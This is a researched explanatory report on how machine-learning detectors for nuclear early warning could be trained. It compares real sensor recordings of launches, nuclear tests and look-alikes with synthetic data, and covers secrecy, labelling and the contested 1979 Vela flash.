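# Training data for AI in nuclear early warning: real sensor recordings and synthetic data

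## What do early-warning systems detect, and where would machine learning fit in?

A nuclear early-warning system is a network of satellites, radars and other sensors that detects missile launches and nuclear explosions, so that a country's leaders learn of an attack while they still have time to respond. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile launched from a submarine near the coast takes much less. Software analyzes the sensor data first, and people then judge its reports.

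Militaries are considering machine learning for part of this work. Traditional warning software follows rules that its designers wrote, whereas a machine-learning program learns patterns from examples and may pick out signals too faint or too varied to describe in rules. But no large nuclear attack has ever happened, so there are no recordings of one to learn from, and governments keep most of their recordings of missile launches secret. Developers can fill part of the gap with synthetic data, which is sensor data generated wholly or partly by a computer. The reliability of a detector trained this way depends on how closely its examples resemble a real attack.

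### One launch through the warning chain

When a missile leaves its silo, its engines burn for roughly three to five minutes, and the exhaust gives off strong infrared radiation. A satellite in high orbit repeatedly images the Earth, and the exhaust appears as a bright spot, often no more than a few pixels across. Software subtracts the background, marks the spots that stand out and links them from one image to the next into a track. A single satellite measures only the direction of the spot, so to locate it in three dimensions, the software has to combine the views of two satellites or fit the spot's motion to a stored profile of how a known missile climbs. The software uses the track to estimate the launch point and heading and, as the burn goes on, the area where the missile will land.

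When the engines stop, the bright exhaust disappears and the warhead coasts through space. Some minutes later, it rises above the horizon of a ground radar, which sends out radio pulses and measures the warhead's distance and speed from the echoes. The United States uses three constellations of infrared satellites and two types of ground radar for missile warning, according to the introduction to a panel of officers in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Missile Warning and Tracking for Next-Gen Threats*. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the Space Force has just retired the last two satellites of a 1970s-era constellation.

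Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, that the system automatically turns a track into an alert when the processed data exceed preset thresholds, such as those for heat or a ballistic trajectory. In the United States, they write, an alert also requires detection by at least two independent sensor systems, a practice known as dual phenomenology when the sensors rely on different physical effects. The alert then goes to command centres, where officials compare it with other sources before anyone decides on a response.

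One place where people do this is the Missile Warning Center inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Its new commander, Captain Gregory Arnold, said in May 2026 that NORAD (the joint US-Canadian air defence command) and other commands assess the centre's warnings, which ultimately reach the president. *Missile Warning Center Passes the Watch in Change of Command Ceremony* (2026), published by the US military's news service, DVIDS, also reports that the centre processed more than 7,700 missile events and 190 space launches under his predecessor. Its crews therefore have plenty of experience with launches, but none with a large nuclear attack.

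People and software sometimes do the same task side by side. DVIDS's *Spc. 3 Aliyah Sharks strengthens missile warning and tracking mission* reports that one junior operator was faster and more accurate than the software at a missile-reporting task every time. The article is a profile praising her and omits the number of trials, so it is weak evidence about automation in general.

Other sensors detect nuclear explosions. An explosion in the atmosphere gives off a characteristic double flash, which light sensors on satellites can time. Seismometers record ground vibration, microphones and underwater hydrophones pick up very low-frequency sound, and air samplers collect radioactive particles and gases. The flash reaches a satellite almost at once, but the particles may take days to drift to a sampler, so they can only confirm what happened. Other events can produce signals similar to each of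 these. For example, lightning can resemble the flash, and earthquakes or mining blasts can resemble the vibration.

### Missile, space rocket, wildfire or cloud?

When the bright spot first appears, it could be a missile or something that looks like one. A rocket carrying a satellite has much the same exhaust. A wildfire is also hot, although it stays in place, and a high cloud can reflect sunlight into the sensor. Engineers use "clutter" to mean anything in a sensor's view that can resemble the target.

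To build a learned detector for such spots, a developer collects recordings of many of them. These are the training data. Each recording needs a label, a record of what the spot truly was. Recordings that contain the event to be detected are positive examples, and the rest are negative examples. Which are which depends on the question that the developer wants the detector to answer:

| Cause of the bright spot | Is it a rocket? | Is it a missile? | Is it an attack? |
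|---|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at the country | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test missile fired into the ocean | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rocket carrying a satellite | Yes | No | No |
| Wildfire | No | No | No |
| Sunlit cloud | No | No | No |

In the first seconds of flight, the events in the top two rows may look identical from orbit. They differ in heading, the number of other launches and the political situation, and little of that information is in the pixels. Positive examples also become scarcer from left to right. Rocket launches of every kind are common, but there are no recordings of a large nuclear attack.

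A detector is judged by its detection rate, which is the share of real events it reports, and by its number of false alarms, which are reports of events that did not happen. A detector usually gives each spot a score and reports those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold allows it to detect fainter missiles but also leads to more false alarms from clouds.

False alarms are the harder problem because attacks are rare, and if no attack ever comes, every attack report is wrong. For example, if a hypothetical sensor recorded 100,000 harmless bright spots a day and the detector mistook one in 10,000 of them for an attack, it would produce ten false alarms a day despite classifying 99.99 per cent of the spots correctly.

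A program can have high overall accuracy and still misidentify every launch of a rare type. If it called every launch that the Missile Warning Center processed a missile, it would be right about 98 per cent of the time but wrong about every space rocket.

Those launches also illustrate distribution shift, a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it receives in use. According to DVIDS, the period included the Russia-Ukraine war, Iranian salvos against Israel and attacks on shipping in the Red Sea. Missiles in regional wars mostly have shorter ranges and shorter burns than intercontinental ones, and they are launched from different places. A detector trained mainly on them might do well in another regional war but less well against hundreds of long-range missiles launched at once, so its score on regional launches would be weak evidence of how it would handle a large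 long-range attack.

### Rules and learned patterns

A rule-based system for the same job might report any spot that stays above a set brightness for five images in a row and moves faster than an aircraft. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024) calls such systems predictable and transparent because their operation follows directly from rules that developers set. If the system reports a sunlit cloud by mistake, an engineer can find the condition that the cloud satisfied and add another to exclude it. But the rules need continuous and extensive updates to cope with new situations. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, write that the if-then systems used in nuclear operations for decades can improve reliability in predictable settings but often do badly in novel ones, because they can only follow the rules they have.

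A learned detector has many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, it predicts the label of each example, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors, repeating this over the whole dataset many times. The developer then applies the trained detector to spots that were not in the training data. It may combine cues that nobody thought to write down, such as a slight flicker together with a certain rate of brightening.

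However, engineers cannot read those cues from the parameters as a list of conditions, and some of the cues may be coincidences in the training data. If all the missiles in the data were launched from a few test ranges, the detector may have learned to recognize the ranges' locations instead of the missiles' exhaust. Tests that used launches from the same ranges would not reveal the error.

Horowitz and colleagues also warn that an opponent can craft inputs that a neural network misreads with high confidence, or can tamper with the training data. In 2019 they judged learned systems too immature to operate without human control in nuclear operations, and thought that cautious government bureaucracies were unlikely to adopt them early.

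A rule-based system has no rule for an event without precedent, and a learned detector has no example of one to train on. Designers can still write a rule from physics without a recording of the event, and they can use the same physics to simulate examples for a learned detector.

### What is publicly known about present use

According to SIPRI's account of 2024, missile early-warning systems rely on rule-based AI. The software identifies a launch and its trajectory from space- or ground-based sensor data and passes the result to human operators for validation. SIPRI lists the lack of good-quality data among the factors that could slow the adoption of newer methods in the nuclear domain, and says that information on nuclear-armed states' plans is severely limited. It found reports that several of these states are interested in machine learning, including Indian research on deep learning for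 radar and a Russian project to add AI to the S-500 air-defence system, but those reports concern other, related military uses.

This has probably changed since in the United States. On 23 September 2025, the Space Force accepted for operations a new delivery of FORGE, the ground system that processes data from its infrared warning satellites. SciTec (2025), the contractor that wrote the processing software, claimed in a press release that the software contains "AI/ML throughout the stack" and that this makes the system much more sensitive, allowing it to detect more and stealthier threats sooner. Space Systems Command, the part of the Space Force that bought the software, also described better sensor processing, longer tracking and faster detection when it announced the delivery, but did not mention AI or machine learning.

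The contractor had a product to promote, and ten days earlier it had announced plans to be acquired by Firefly Aerospace. Its phrase could also cover very different things, from a learned component that cleans up images to one that classifies a spot as a missile or something else. The release is decent evidence that the American warning chain uses machine learning somewhere, but it doesn't show how much the chain depends on it.

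In March 2026, Space Systems Command went a little further in an official statement, setting out a framework with three levels of AI: enterprise, functional and mission-specific. The mission-specific level covers custom-built applications. *Space Force Adopts AI Framework to Strengthen Decision-Making* (Edwards, 2026) gives the example of systems that help missile warning operators identify tracked threats. That places AI at the stage where tracks are identified, with an operator still present.

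FORGE has begun to take in data from another satellite, a wide-field-of-view craft launched in 2022, according to a company statement in Defense Daily's *Firefly Aerospace Says Space Systems Command Using FORGE for WFOV Satellite*. A new sensor causes distribution shift for any learned component trained on images from older satellites.

Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that the US is integrating advanced AI into its nuclear command systems. They expect warning systems to use it to combine data from several sensors and so produce fewer false positives. They acknowledge that much of the subject is classified and that they inferred a good deal from official speeches, posture documents and contractors' pages. In one of those documents, General Anthony Cotton, commander of US Strategic Command when they wrote, called AI central to modernizing nuclear command and control but insisted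 that humans would keep the final say on nuclear use.

### The Defense Innovation Unit's request

The most detailed public statement of what the Pentagon wants is *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a September 2026 request to companies from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the military. DIU says current tools have trouble telling apart objects that fly close together, following new threats and keeping their models of those threats up to date. It wants software that merges live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated account of space and missile threats.

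The system must display data within five seconds of their arrival, and the goal is two. It must handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute in normal use and bursts of up to about 5 gigabytes. Outputs need confidence scores, transparent reasoning and a record of where the data came from. They must serve human operators and feed other machines directly. Alerts should support workflows in which an analyst takes part, a person only supervises, or everything is automatic.

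Under the request's terms, vendors have to document their training and test data, and how they generated them, for the government to evaluate. The ability to generate or use synthetic data counts in a bidder's favour, and so does a demonstrated ability to validate a model against "representative operational test cases", though the request does not define "representative". Vendors should expect to demonstrate their products in an unclassified test environment, so their first demonstration will probably use public, declassified or simulated data, even though the finished system is to take in classified reports. The burst requirement raises a related difficulty, because a large attack is an obvious cause of such a burst and no vendor has recordings of such an attack.

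Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, places the request in the context of recent missile and drone wars, in which overworked operators have to decide quickly where to use scarce interceptors. The request is not specifically for nuclear early warning, but sorting missile tracks to allocate interceptors is similar to the bright-spot problem, and many of the surrounding command systems serve both conventional and nuclear missions.

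### Detecting an event and forecasting one

DIU also wants its software to uncover "predictive threat behaviors", which is a different task from detection. When a system detects a missile launch, somebody can in principle find out afterwards whether there was one and label the data correctly. A model trained to forecast whether a crisis will turn into a war would have few past crises between nuclear powers to learn from, and no two are much alike. The correct label is also often unavailable, because nobody can establish how a crisis would have ended had one side acted differently.

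Advising a leader is even further removed from detection. Saltini and colleagues treat it as part of decision support, which draws on warning data but also weighs courses of action, and there is no historical set of nuclear decisions labeled with the right answers. More satellite recordings or better simulated exhaust plumes would do little for either task. Sensor data, real or synthetic, can help with detection because the examples have a physical signature that an instrument can record and a simulator can try to reproduce.

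Even for detection, little information about training data is public. Neither SciTec nor Space Systems Command describes the examples used to train any part of FORGE, how many there were, or what share came from a simulator. DIU asks for such documentation on the government's behalf but does not mention publishing it. A technical paper or contract document may describe the training set of an operational nuclear warning system, but the public announcements do not. Evidence on how well such detectors work must therefore come from comparable public tasks, such as finding small hot objects in infrared images or distinguishing explosions from earthquakes in seismic records, where researchers publish both their data and their errors.

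## How many real recordings exist of launches, nuclear explosions and attacks?

Sensors have recorded thousands of missile and rocket launches, and countries have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945, most of them with instruments running nearby. Nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack. Recordings of some other events are scarce or old. For example, there are only a few of intercontinental missiles launched on the path they would fly in a war, and all recordings of nuclear explosions in the open air are decades old.

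Developers' options differ for each gap. A small collection grows as more tests take place, but an old one stays the same size and comes from instruments that no longer fly. For an event that has never happened, developers have to use computer-generated examples.

Published totals are for events rather than recordings. Two satellites may record the same launch, and a launch outside every sensor's view leaves no recording, so the totals are only a rough guide to the amount of data.

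### Launches reported by US satellites

American officials have given several figures for what their infrared satellites report, but the figures cover different kinds of events. In 2016 an Air Force colonel, Kerri Mellor, said that the satellites detected and tracked over 300 missile events and over 10,000 "events of interest" in a typical year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, a reference page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives 8,000 infrared events of all kinds for 2014 and over 7,000 for the first eight months of 2015. Thousands of events a year have nothing to do with missiles, and the sensors can pick up fires, explosions and plane crashes.

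The missile numbers have since grown. *A Changing of the Guard for Missile Warning Guardians* (Grim, 2025) reports that Lieutenant General David Miller, then head of Space Operations Command, said in July 2025 that warning crews had tracked thousands of missile launches and tens of thousands of infrared events in two years. The 7,700 missile events that DVIDS credited to the Missile Warning Center are of the same order of magnitude. Futurism's *Tracking Missiles* quotes a Lockheed Martin statement that puts the world total at more than 1,000 ballistic missile launches a year. The company builds the satellites and was promoting one of them at the time.

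Recent wars probably explain most of the rise from 300 a year to thousands in two years, but differences in what was counted may explain some of it. None of these statements specifies whether a salvo of 20 missiles is one event or 20, or whether small battlefield rockets count. They also don't break the total down by range, the detail a developer of a nuclear warning detector would most want to know.

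According to CSIS, the US National Air and Space Intelligence Center keeps a catalogue of the infrared and electromagnetic signatures of aircraft, missiles and other military hardware. The catalogue is close to a set of labeled positive examples, but its size is secret.

### Space rockets and test missiles

Satellite launches are the steadiest source of launch recordings. *The military's squad of satellite trackers is now routinely going on alert* (Clark, 2025) reports that one takes place almost every day. The US military knows in advance when SpaceX will launch and where the rockets are going, so it has the label before the recording. According to Space Systems Command, the range at Vandenberg in California supported 51 launches in 2024, compared with four to six a year about five years earlier.

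These launches are less varied than one might expect from their number. SpaceX accounts for a large share of them and launches nearly all of its satellites on the Falcon 9, which burns kerosene. Many intercontinental missiles burn solid fuel, which leaves hot particles in the exhaust and changes how it looks in the infrared. A detector trained on a hundred Falcon 9 recordings would gain little from the five-hundredth, which may add nothing about solid-fuel missiles.

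Tests of intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles are much rarer, and no public tally covers them all. The United States usually launches a few unarmed Minuteman III missiles a year from Vandenberg, and its navy has launched the submarine-based Trident II more than 190 times since the late 1980s. Russia tests both kinds. In August 2026 it fired a mobile solid-fuel missile from Plesetsk, in the northwest, to the Kura range in Kamchatka, according to *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban* (Gungor, 2026).

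China tests mostly within its own territory, but in September 2024 it fired an intercontinental missile far into the Pacific, for the first time since 1980. North Korea has flown such missiles since 2017, always on steep arcs that end in nearby seas, so their climb looks different from that of a missile aimed at North America. France and India test long-range missiles occasionally. Britain's two most recent known Trident tests, in 2016 and 2024, both failed.

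Worldwide, there are probably a few dozen test launches of long-range missiles a year at most. These tests also come from a small number of test sites and known patrol areas, whereas a real attack would come from silo fields, roads and submarines from which missiles have seldom or never been launched.

Older recordings could make up some of the shortfall, since the Cold War powers tested more often. Those tests were observed by the Defense Support Program's satellites, the last two of which have just been retired. The first was launched in 1970, and the program eventually grew to 23 satellites, according to Albon. The Air Force wanted the replacement sensors to be three times as sensitive and observe each place twice as often, in several infrared wavelengths, according to CSIS. A recording from 1985 may show the right kind of missile, but it has fewer images of the climb than a modern satellite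 would take and lacks some of the wavelengths.

### Salvos fired in wars

Wars have provided many real attacks to record, though not with nuclear weapons. In January 2020, Iran fired more than a dozen missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops. According to Air Force Times' *How the Space Force foiled an Iranian missile attack* (2021), the satellites detected the exhaust just as they would for a space launch, and operators could tell the class of missile and where it was heading.

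Much larger salvos followed. The Long War Journal's *Iranian ballistic missile operations* (2026) lists 15 operations between January 2024 and June 2026, compiled from government statements, news reports and social media. Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel in April 2024 and 180 to 200 on 1 October 2024. It fired around 550 to 570 during the twelve-day war in June 2025, and more than 1,400 between 28 February and 8 April 2026. Nine smaller operations followed, the largest with about 30 missiles. The 15 operations total roughly 2,400 missiles.

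US sensors appear to have detected many of these launches. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning* describes alarms going off in quick succession for American crews in April 2024, when Iran launched some 300 ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and drones together. *No one can hear you screen* (Combs, 2026) reports that General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, said in April 2026 that his systems could detect Iran's launches and inform forces in the field in real time. Neither account gives the share of launches that the satellites missed.

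The count for 2026 is uncertain. By 9 April the United Arab Emirates had reported 537 ballistic missiles and Kuwait 354, according to A News's *Iran targeted 7 Arab countries with 6,413 missiles, drones* (2026). TRT World's *Iran's operational momentum persists despite US claims of capacity degradation* cites an Israeli institute's count of about 600 missiles fired at Israel by the end of March. These three numbers add up to almost 1,500. A News lists another 525 missiles for Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and Qatar combined, but doesn't separate ballistic from cruise missiles. The Long War Journal's "1,400+" may therefore be well short of the true total. A gap of several hundred matters for training because a developer who checks recordings against public reports can't tell whether an extra bright spot was a false alarm or an unlisted missile.

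Russia's war against Ukraine has added hundreds of ballistic missile launches a year. Hoffmann estimates in a Ukrainian article, *Скільки балістичних ракет виробляє росія* ("How many ballistic missiles does Russia produce?"), that Russia fired at most 200 to 250 Iskander-M ballistic missiles in 2024 and probably no more than 350 to 400 in 2025. He warns that Ukrainian reports often lump the Iskander-M together with the North Korean KN-23. Shumlianskyi (2026), in *How many more missiles does Russia have*, counts at least 794 Iskander-M, KN-23 and related RM-48U missiles between 1 January and 27 August 2026, including 174 in July. Another 866 were cruise missiles, which fly low on small jet engines for most of their route and give an infrared satellite much less to detect.

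A developer therefore has access, in principle, to recordings of thousands of real missiles fired in attacks, some of them in large groups. However, the Iranian missiles in the large salvos were short- and medium-range types, and the Iskander-M flies about 500 kilometres. These missiles burn for less time than an intercontinental missile and lack its sequence of stages.

The nearest thing to a recording of a mass launch of long-range missiles is a Soviet exercise in August 1991, when the submarine *Novomoskovsk* launched 16 ballistic missiles in under four minutes. But Russia alone has about 300 intercontinental missiles on land and more on submarines, and a large attack could come from several launch areas at once.

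### Nuclear explosions

The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, counts 2,055 nuclear tests, according to Lendon (2026), in *Good news*. His country figures add up to 2,056:

| Country | Tests |
|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 |
| Soviet Union/Russia | 715 |
| France | 210 |
| China | 45 |
| United Kingdom | 45 |
| North Korea | 6 |
| India | 3 |
| Pakistan | 2 |

The association counts 528 of the tests as atmospheric, including the few under water and in space, and 1,528 as underground. A 1963 treaty banned tests everywhere except underground (Hall, 2026, *30 years later*). France and China did not join it and kept testing in the air. China carried out the last atmospheric test on 16 October 1980.

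Very few real recordings exist for training a detector to spot the double flash of a nuclear explosion from orbit. The United States did not have suitable light sensors in orbit until the second half of the 1960s, after American and Soviet atmospheric tests had ended. Those sensors could record only the remaining French and Chinese atmospheric tests, perhaps 70 at most. All of these took place at remote test sites, none over a city or during a missile attack.

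Recordings of nuclear explosions in space date from the high-altitude tests that the United States and the Soviet Union conducted between 1958 and 1962, before either had a working satellite warning network. No modern warning sensor has operated through such an explosion. An explosion at that height disturbs the upper atmosphere and can block radar over a wide area, so a country might use one to begin an attack.

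Many more seismic recordings exist, because most nuclear tests took place underground, and more recently than those in the atmosphere. Modern digital instruments around the world made good recordings of North Korea's six tests, in 2006, 2009, 2013, 2016 (two) and 2017. All six took place in tunnels at one site, so a detector trained on them could learn the site's geology along with the features of an explosion.

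As of September 2026, the last confirmed nuclear test was North Korea's on 3 September 2017. The pause since then became the longest of the nuclear age in January 2026. President Trump has accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Trump and President Putin have both threatened to resume testing. If they did, the tests would probably be underground, so they would add seismic recordings but no recordings of flashes.

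The two wartime explosions, over Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, left even less sensor data. American aircraft dropped pressure gauges by parachute, and their crews took some film. There were no satellites at the time, and neither attack included a missile launch because aircraft dropped the bombs.

### Backgrounds and look-alikes

A detector also needs negative examples, and ordinary background is the easiest data to collect. The US satellites image the Earth's whole surface every 10 seconds, according to CSIS, or more than three million times a year. They send the raw scenes to the ground along with the events their onboard software picks out, according to a Space Systems Command fact sheet. Almost every scene shows clouds, sea and land with no missile.

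However, once a detector has trained on many images of open ocean, it learns little from more of them. The most useful negative examples resemble the target, and they are scarce because they depend on coincidences. For example, sunlight has to strike a high cloud at a particular angle to the satellite, or a gas pipeline has to explode near a missile base. Mellor's 10,000 events of interest a year amount to about one for every 300 sweeps of the Earth, and most of those events are probably easy to explain. Years of background recordings can therefore contain very few examples of the kind that causes false alarms.

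Satellites that watch for nuclear explosions also record fireballs, the bright flashes given off by large meteors as they break up in the atmosphere. NASA publishes a table of around a thousand fireballs reported by US government sensors since 1988. It lists the time and estimated energy of each and, for many, the location, altitude and speed. In 2022 the Space Force also released light curves, which show how a fireball's brightness rose and fell. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere has a double flash and a fireball normally doesn't, so the curves are real examples of what a detector of nuclear flashes has to reject.

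Most of these thousand or so fireballs released less than a kiloton of energy (the equivalent of a thousand tons of TNT), far below a typical nuclear weapon. The largest, over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, released about 440 kilotons, and the next largest, over the Bering Sea in 2018, about 170. The table therefore has hundreds of small flashes to train a detector on, but only a few as powerful as a strategic warhead. The public records also leave out the original sensor images, so they can't be used to train a detector that works directly on such images.

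### The inventory

The last column below describes how much real data exists for training a present-day detector.

| Event | Public count | Dates | Source of the count | Real examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space launches | Almost one a day | 2025 | Clark | Many |
| Iranian ballistic missiles fired in attacks | About 2,400 | January 2024 to June 2026 | The Long War Journal | Many, but short- and medium-range |
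| Iskander-M, KN-23 and RM-48U missiles fired at Ukraine | At least 794 | January to August 2026 | Shumlianskyi | Many, but short-range |
| Intercontinental and submarine-launched missile tests | No public total | Continuing | None | Few each year; older ones from retired sensors |
| Underground nuclear explosions | 1,528 | Last in 2017 | Arms Control Association | Many, but only six since 1998 |
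| Nuclear explosions in the air, under water or in space | 528 | 1945 to 1980 | Arms Control Association | Only old |
| Nuclear weapons used in war | 2 | August 1945 | Lendon | Only old, with almost no sensor data |
| Large nuclear attack | 0 | Never | None | None |
| Ordinary background | One sweep every 10 seconds | Continuing | CSIS | Very many |
| Fireballs | About 1,000 | Since 1988 | NASA | Many small, very few large |

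### Is it true that there is no training data?

Sceptics of AI in nuclear systems often say that it has no data to learn from. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) says of training data for fighting nuclear wars that "there is none". That is true for the task the article discusses, machines deciding whether to use nuclear weapons.

*Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) makes a similar point about human forecasters. It says that nuclear weapons have been used in one war, and that this war's relevance today is doubtful because Japan didn't know the weapons existed and so could not be coerced by the threat of them. It also cites eight forecasters with excellent records who estimated, in March 2022, the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month; the highest estimate was about four million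 times the lowest.

The claim is too strong when applied to sensors. There are thousands of real examples for training a detector to recognize a rocket's exhaust, and more arrive every week. There are also thousands for training it to tell a missile from a space rocket, although long-range missiles make up a small part of them. Only the task of recognizing a large nuclear attack has no real examples.

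For a mass attack, the claim is correct, because recordings of single launches only partly show what a detector would face. Software that examines each bright spot separately does much the same job whether there is one missile or 300. But it also has to link the spots into tracks, and with hundreds of missiles climbing close together it has more chances to join two of them by mistake. Some missiles would come from places with no history of launches, and early nuclear explosions could blind sensors or disturb radar while later missiles were still in flight. The regional salvos offer some practice with tracking many missiles at once, but they contain no nuclear explosions or intercontinental missiles.

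Paul Scharre, who co-wrote *A Stable Nuclear Future*, has made the best-known version of the argument. In a 2025 debate covered in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro argued that AI could identify missiles and their flight paths faster, giving a president more time to decide. Scharre replied by asking what the training data for a nuclear war would be. He compared the problem with self-driving cars, which have abundant data from real roads but still drive well in some settings and then, without warning, hit concrete barriers, parked fire trucks or pedestrians. He said an error rate that people might accept in cars would be far too high for nuclear command.

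His comparison is persuasive about how such systems fail. A car can have data from millions of miles of driving but very few examples of a fire truck parked across its lane, and a warning detector can have data from thousands of launches but none from a mass attack. The comparison is a weaker guide to how often a warning detector would go wrong, because recognizing a rocket's exhaust is a narrower task than driving through a city, and the US system requires a second sensor to confirm a report.

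Driverless cars have also improved. By the company's own figures, Waymo's driverless taxis have had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers over tens of millions of miles. Waymo achieved this partly by driving on real roads, finding the situations its cars handled badly and correcting the software. Developers of warning detectors can do the same for space launches and regional missiles, but not for a large nuclear attack.

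Scharre was most worried about a system that performs well in peacetime and fails in a crisis unlike anything in its training data. By then, he argued, its operators might have come to trust it after years of correct reports and stopped checking for themselves.

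## Why is it hard to turn real recordings into a training set?

Developers can train on a recording of a launch only if they can obtain it and find out what it shows. Even then, the recording may come from a sensor that is no longer in use, or from a test held under conditions unlike those of an attack. Thousands of recorded launches can therefore yield a small and unbalanced training set.

### Secrecy and access

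Governments classify infrared recordings of foreign missiles largely because of what they reveal about the satellites. An adversary could use the raw images to work out how faint an exhaust plume the sensor can detect and how often it observes each place, then design a missile to exploit the gaps. The images of a North Korean test therefore stay secret even after North Korea has shown the launch on television.

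American agencies keep their most sensitive material in separate compartments, and even someone with a security clearance needs permission to enter each one. A developer who wants to pair a satellite image with a label based on an intercepted radio signal may need permission from two organizations. A company also can't apply for clearance of its own premises; a government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it. So a start-up with a promising detector may have no real missile recordings to train it on until after it wins a contract.

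*Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (Deng, 2023), a primer from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, cites a July 2020 survey on how data moved within the US Department of Defense. Of the military and civilian staff surveyed, 29 per cent said more than 75 per cent of the data reached the right people. Among active-duty personnel, 11 per cent said data reached the right analysts at least three-quarters of the time, and 65 per cent said troops spent more time looking for the right data than using it. Staff named isolated databases and closed-off departments among the most common obstacles.

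The survey is six years old and recorded opinions about surveillance data in general, so it is only indirect evidence about missile warning. But other countries share the Pentagon's problem. According to Deng, Australia, Britain and Canada all described isolated data in their 2021 defence data strategies. SIPRI noted in 2024 that access to classified nuclear data is limited even within national security circles. Such limits would leave few people able to inspect the training data and find out why a detector made a mistake.

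An agency that trains a detector on secret recordings may also have to keep the detector secret, because attackers can sometimes recover information about training data from a trained model. SIPRI lists this among the risks of military AI. That secrecy would make the detector harder for outside researchers or allies to test.

### Establishing what a recording shows

In the 2020 survey, 32 per cent of defence civilians and 13 per cent of active-duty personnel said their agency had systems to label data effectively. SIPRI reports that the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has since planned a large five-year investment in labelling services for satellite imagery, worth $700 million according to the news headline SIPRI cites.

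That money helps most where a person can label an image by looking at it, as with a photograph of a ship in harbour. A bright spot a few pixels across doesn't contain enough detail for that, so its label has to come from other information about the same event.

Some of that information can arrive before a Russian test launch. Under a 1988 agreement, Russia and the United States tell each other at least 24 hours in advance when and where they will launch an intercontinental or submarine-launched missile, and where it should land. Analysts can match the notice to a bright spot that appears at the right place and time. Radar tracks show whether the object followed the announced path, and intercepted radio signals may help identify the type of missile.

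However, a notice describes a planned launch, and the plan can change. If a country postpones a test and launches something else nearby, a program that automatically matches notices to recordings could attach the wrong label. Many of the launches of most interest also have no notice, because no country announces a wartime salvo and the 1988 agreement binds only two countries.

A wider arrangement, the Hague Code of Conduct, has about 140 members that promise to give notice of launches. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan are not members, according to Eurasia Review's *More Than 40 Countries Urge 24-Hour Notice Before Ballistic Missile Tests*. In July 2026, China fired a strategic missile from a submarine after giving several Pacific countries only a few hours' notice. *41 nations urge 24-hour advance notice for ballistic missile, space launches* (Gokce, 2026) reports that 41 countries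 responded the following month with a statement asking for at least 24 hours' notice of such launches, including the missile's class, launch area and planned trajectory. Those details would make good labels for recordings of the launches, but China's ambassador rejected the statement.

The best labels come from telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits during a test flight so its engineers can see how it performed. Telemetry can show to within a fraction of a second when each stage burned out and when the missile released its payload. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, the two countries could exchange telemetry on up to five launches each per year.

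Russia stopped taking part in the New START telemetry exchange in February 2023. The United States announced on 1 June that it would no longer provide telemetry either, according to the US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). The two sides had to agree each year on the number of launches to cover, and Russia refused to meet to set that number. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, the exchange had been stopped for almost three years, and there was no longer a framework for restarting it.

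The treaty could never have covered more than a few dozen Russian launches, so the number lost is small, but those launches had unusually reliable labels. The United States can still try to intercept telemetry. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* counts telemetry intelligence among the "National Technical Means", the classified methods countries use to monitor one another. But an intercepted signal may be incomplete or encrypted, and analysts may have to guess which measurement each channel carries.

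Launch notices have outlasted New START. The US Department of State said in 2023 that it was still sending them under the 1988 agreement, and Russia's foreign ministry said in August 2026 that it gives them to the United States on a reciprocal basis, according to the Russian state outlet RT. On the day the treaty expired, the Russian military analyst Igor Korotchenko called the exchange essential in TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications*.

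When no outside information is available, a developer may use the existing warning software's output as the label. A detector trained on these labels learns to copy the old software, including its mistakes. If the software has always classified a certain kind of sunlit cloud as a missile, the new detector will score well for doing the same.

### The flash of 22 September 1979

Sometimes even a long investigation fails to establish how a recording should be labelled. On 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite, built to watch for nuclear tests, recorded a double flash from the far south of the Atlantic or Indian Ocean. Vela satellites had recorded about 40 earlier double flashes, and other evidence had tied them to nuclear tests. This one looked like an explosion of a few kilotons, but no country admitted to a test. Many analysts suspected Israel, perhaps with South African help.

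A White House panel led by the engineer Jack Ruina concluded in 1980 that the flash was probably not a nuclear explosion. The satellite's two light sensors disagreed about its brightness in a way they had not during known tests. The panel suggested that a tiny meteoroid had struck the satellite and knocked off fragments that reflected sunlight into the sensors. American aircraft also collected air samples and found no radioactive debris.

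Other government scientists disagreed at the time. The Naval Research Laboratory found underwater sound signals that it considered consistent with a nuclear explosion near the Prince Edward Islands, between South Africa and Antarctica. In 2018, Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright argued that these signals, together with radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep, were strong evidence of a test. Many specialists now agree, but no government has admitted to a test, and nobody has produced debris from the site.

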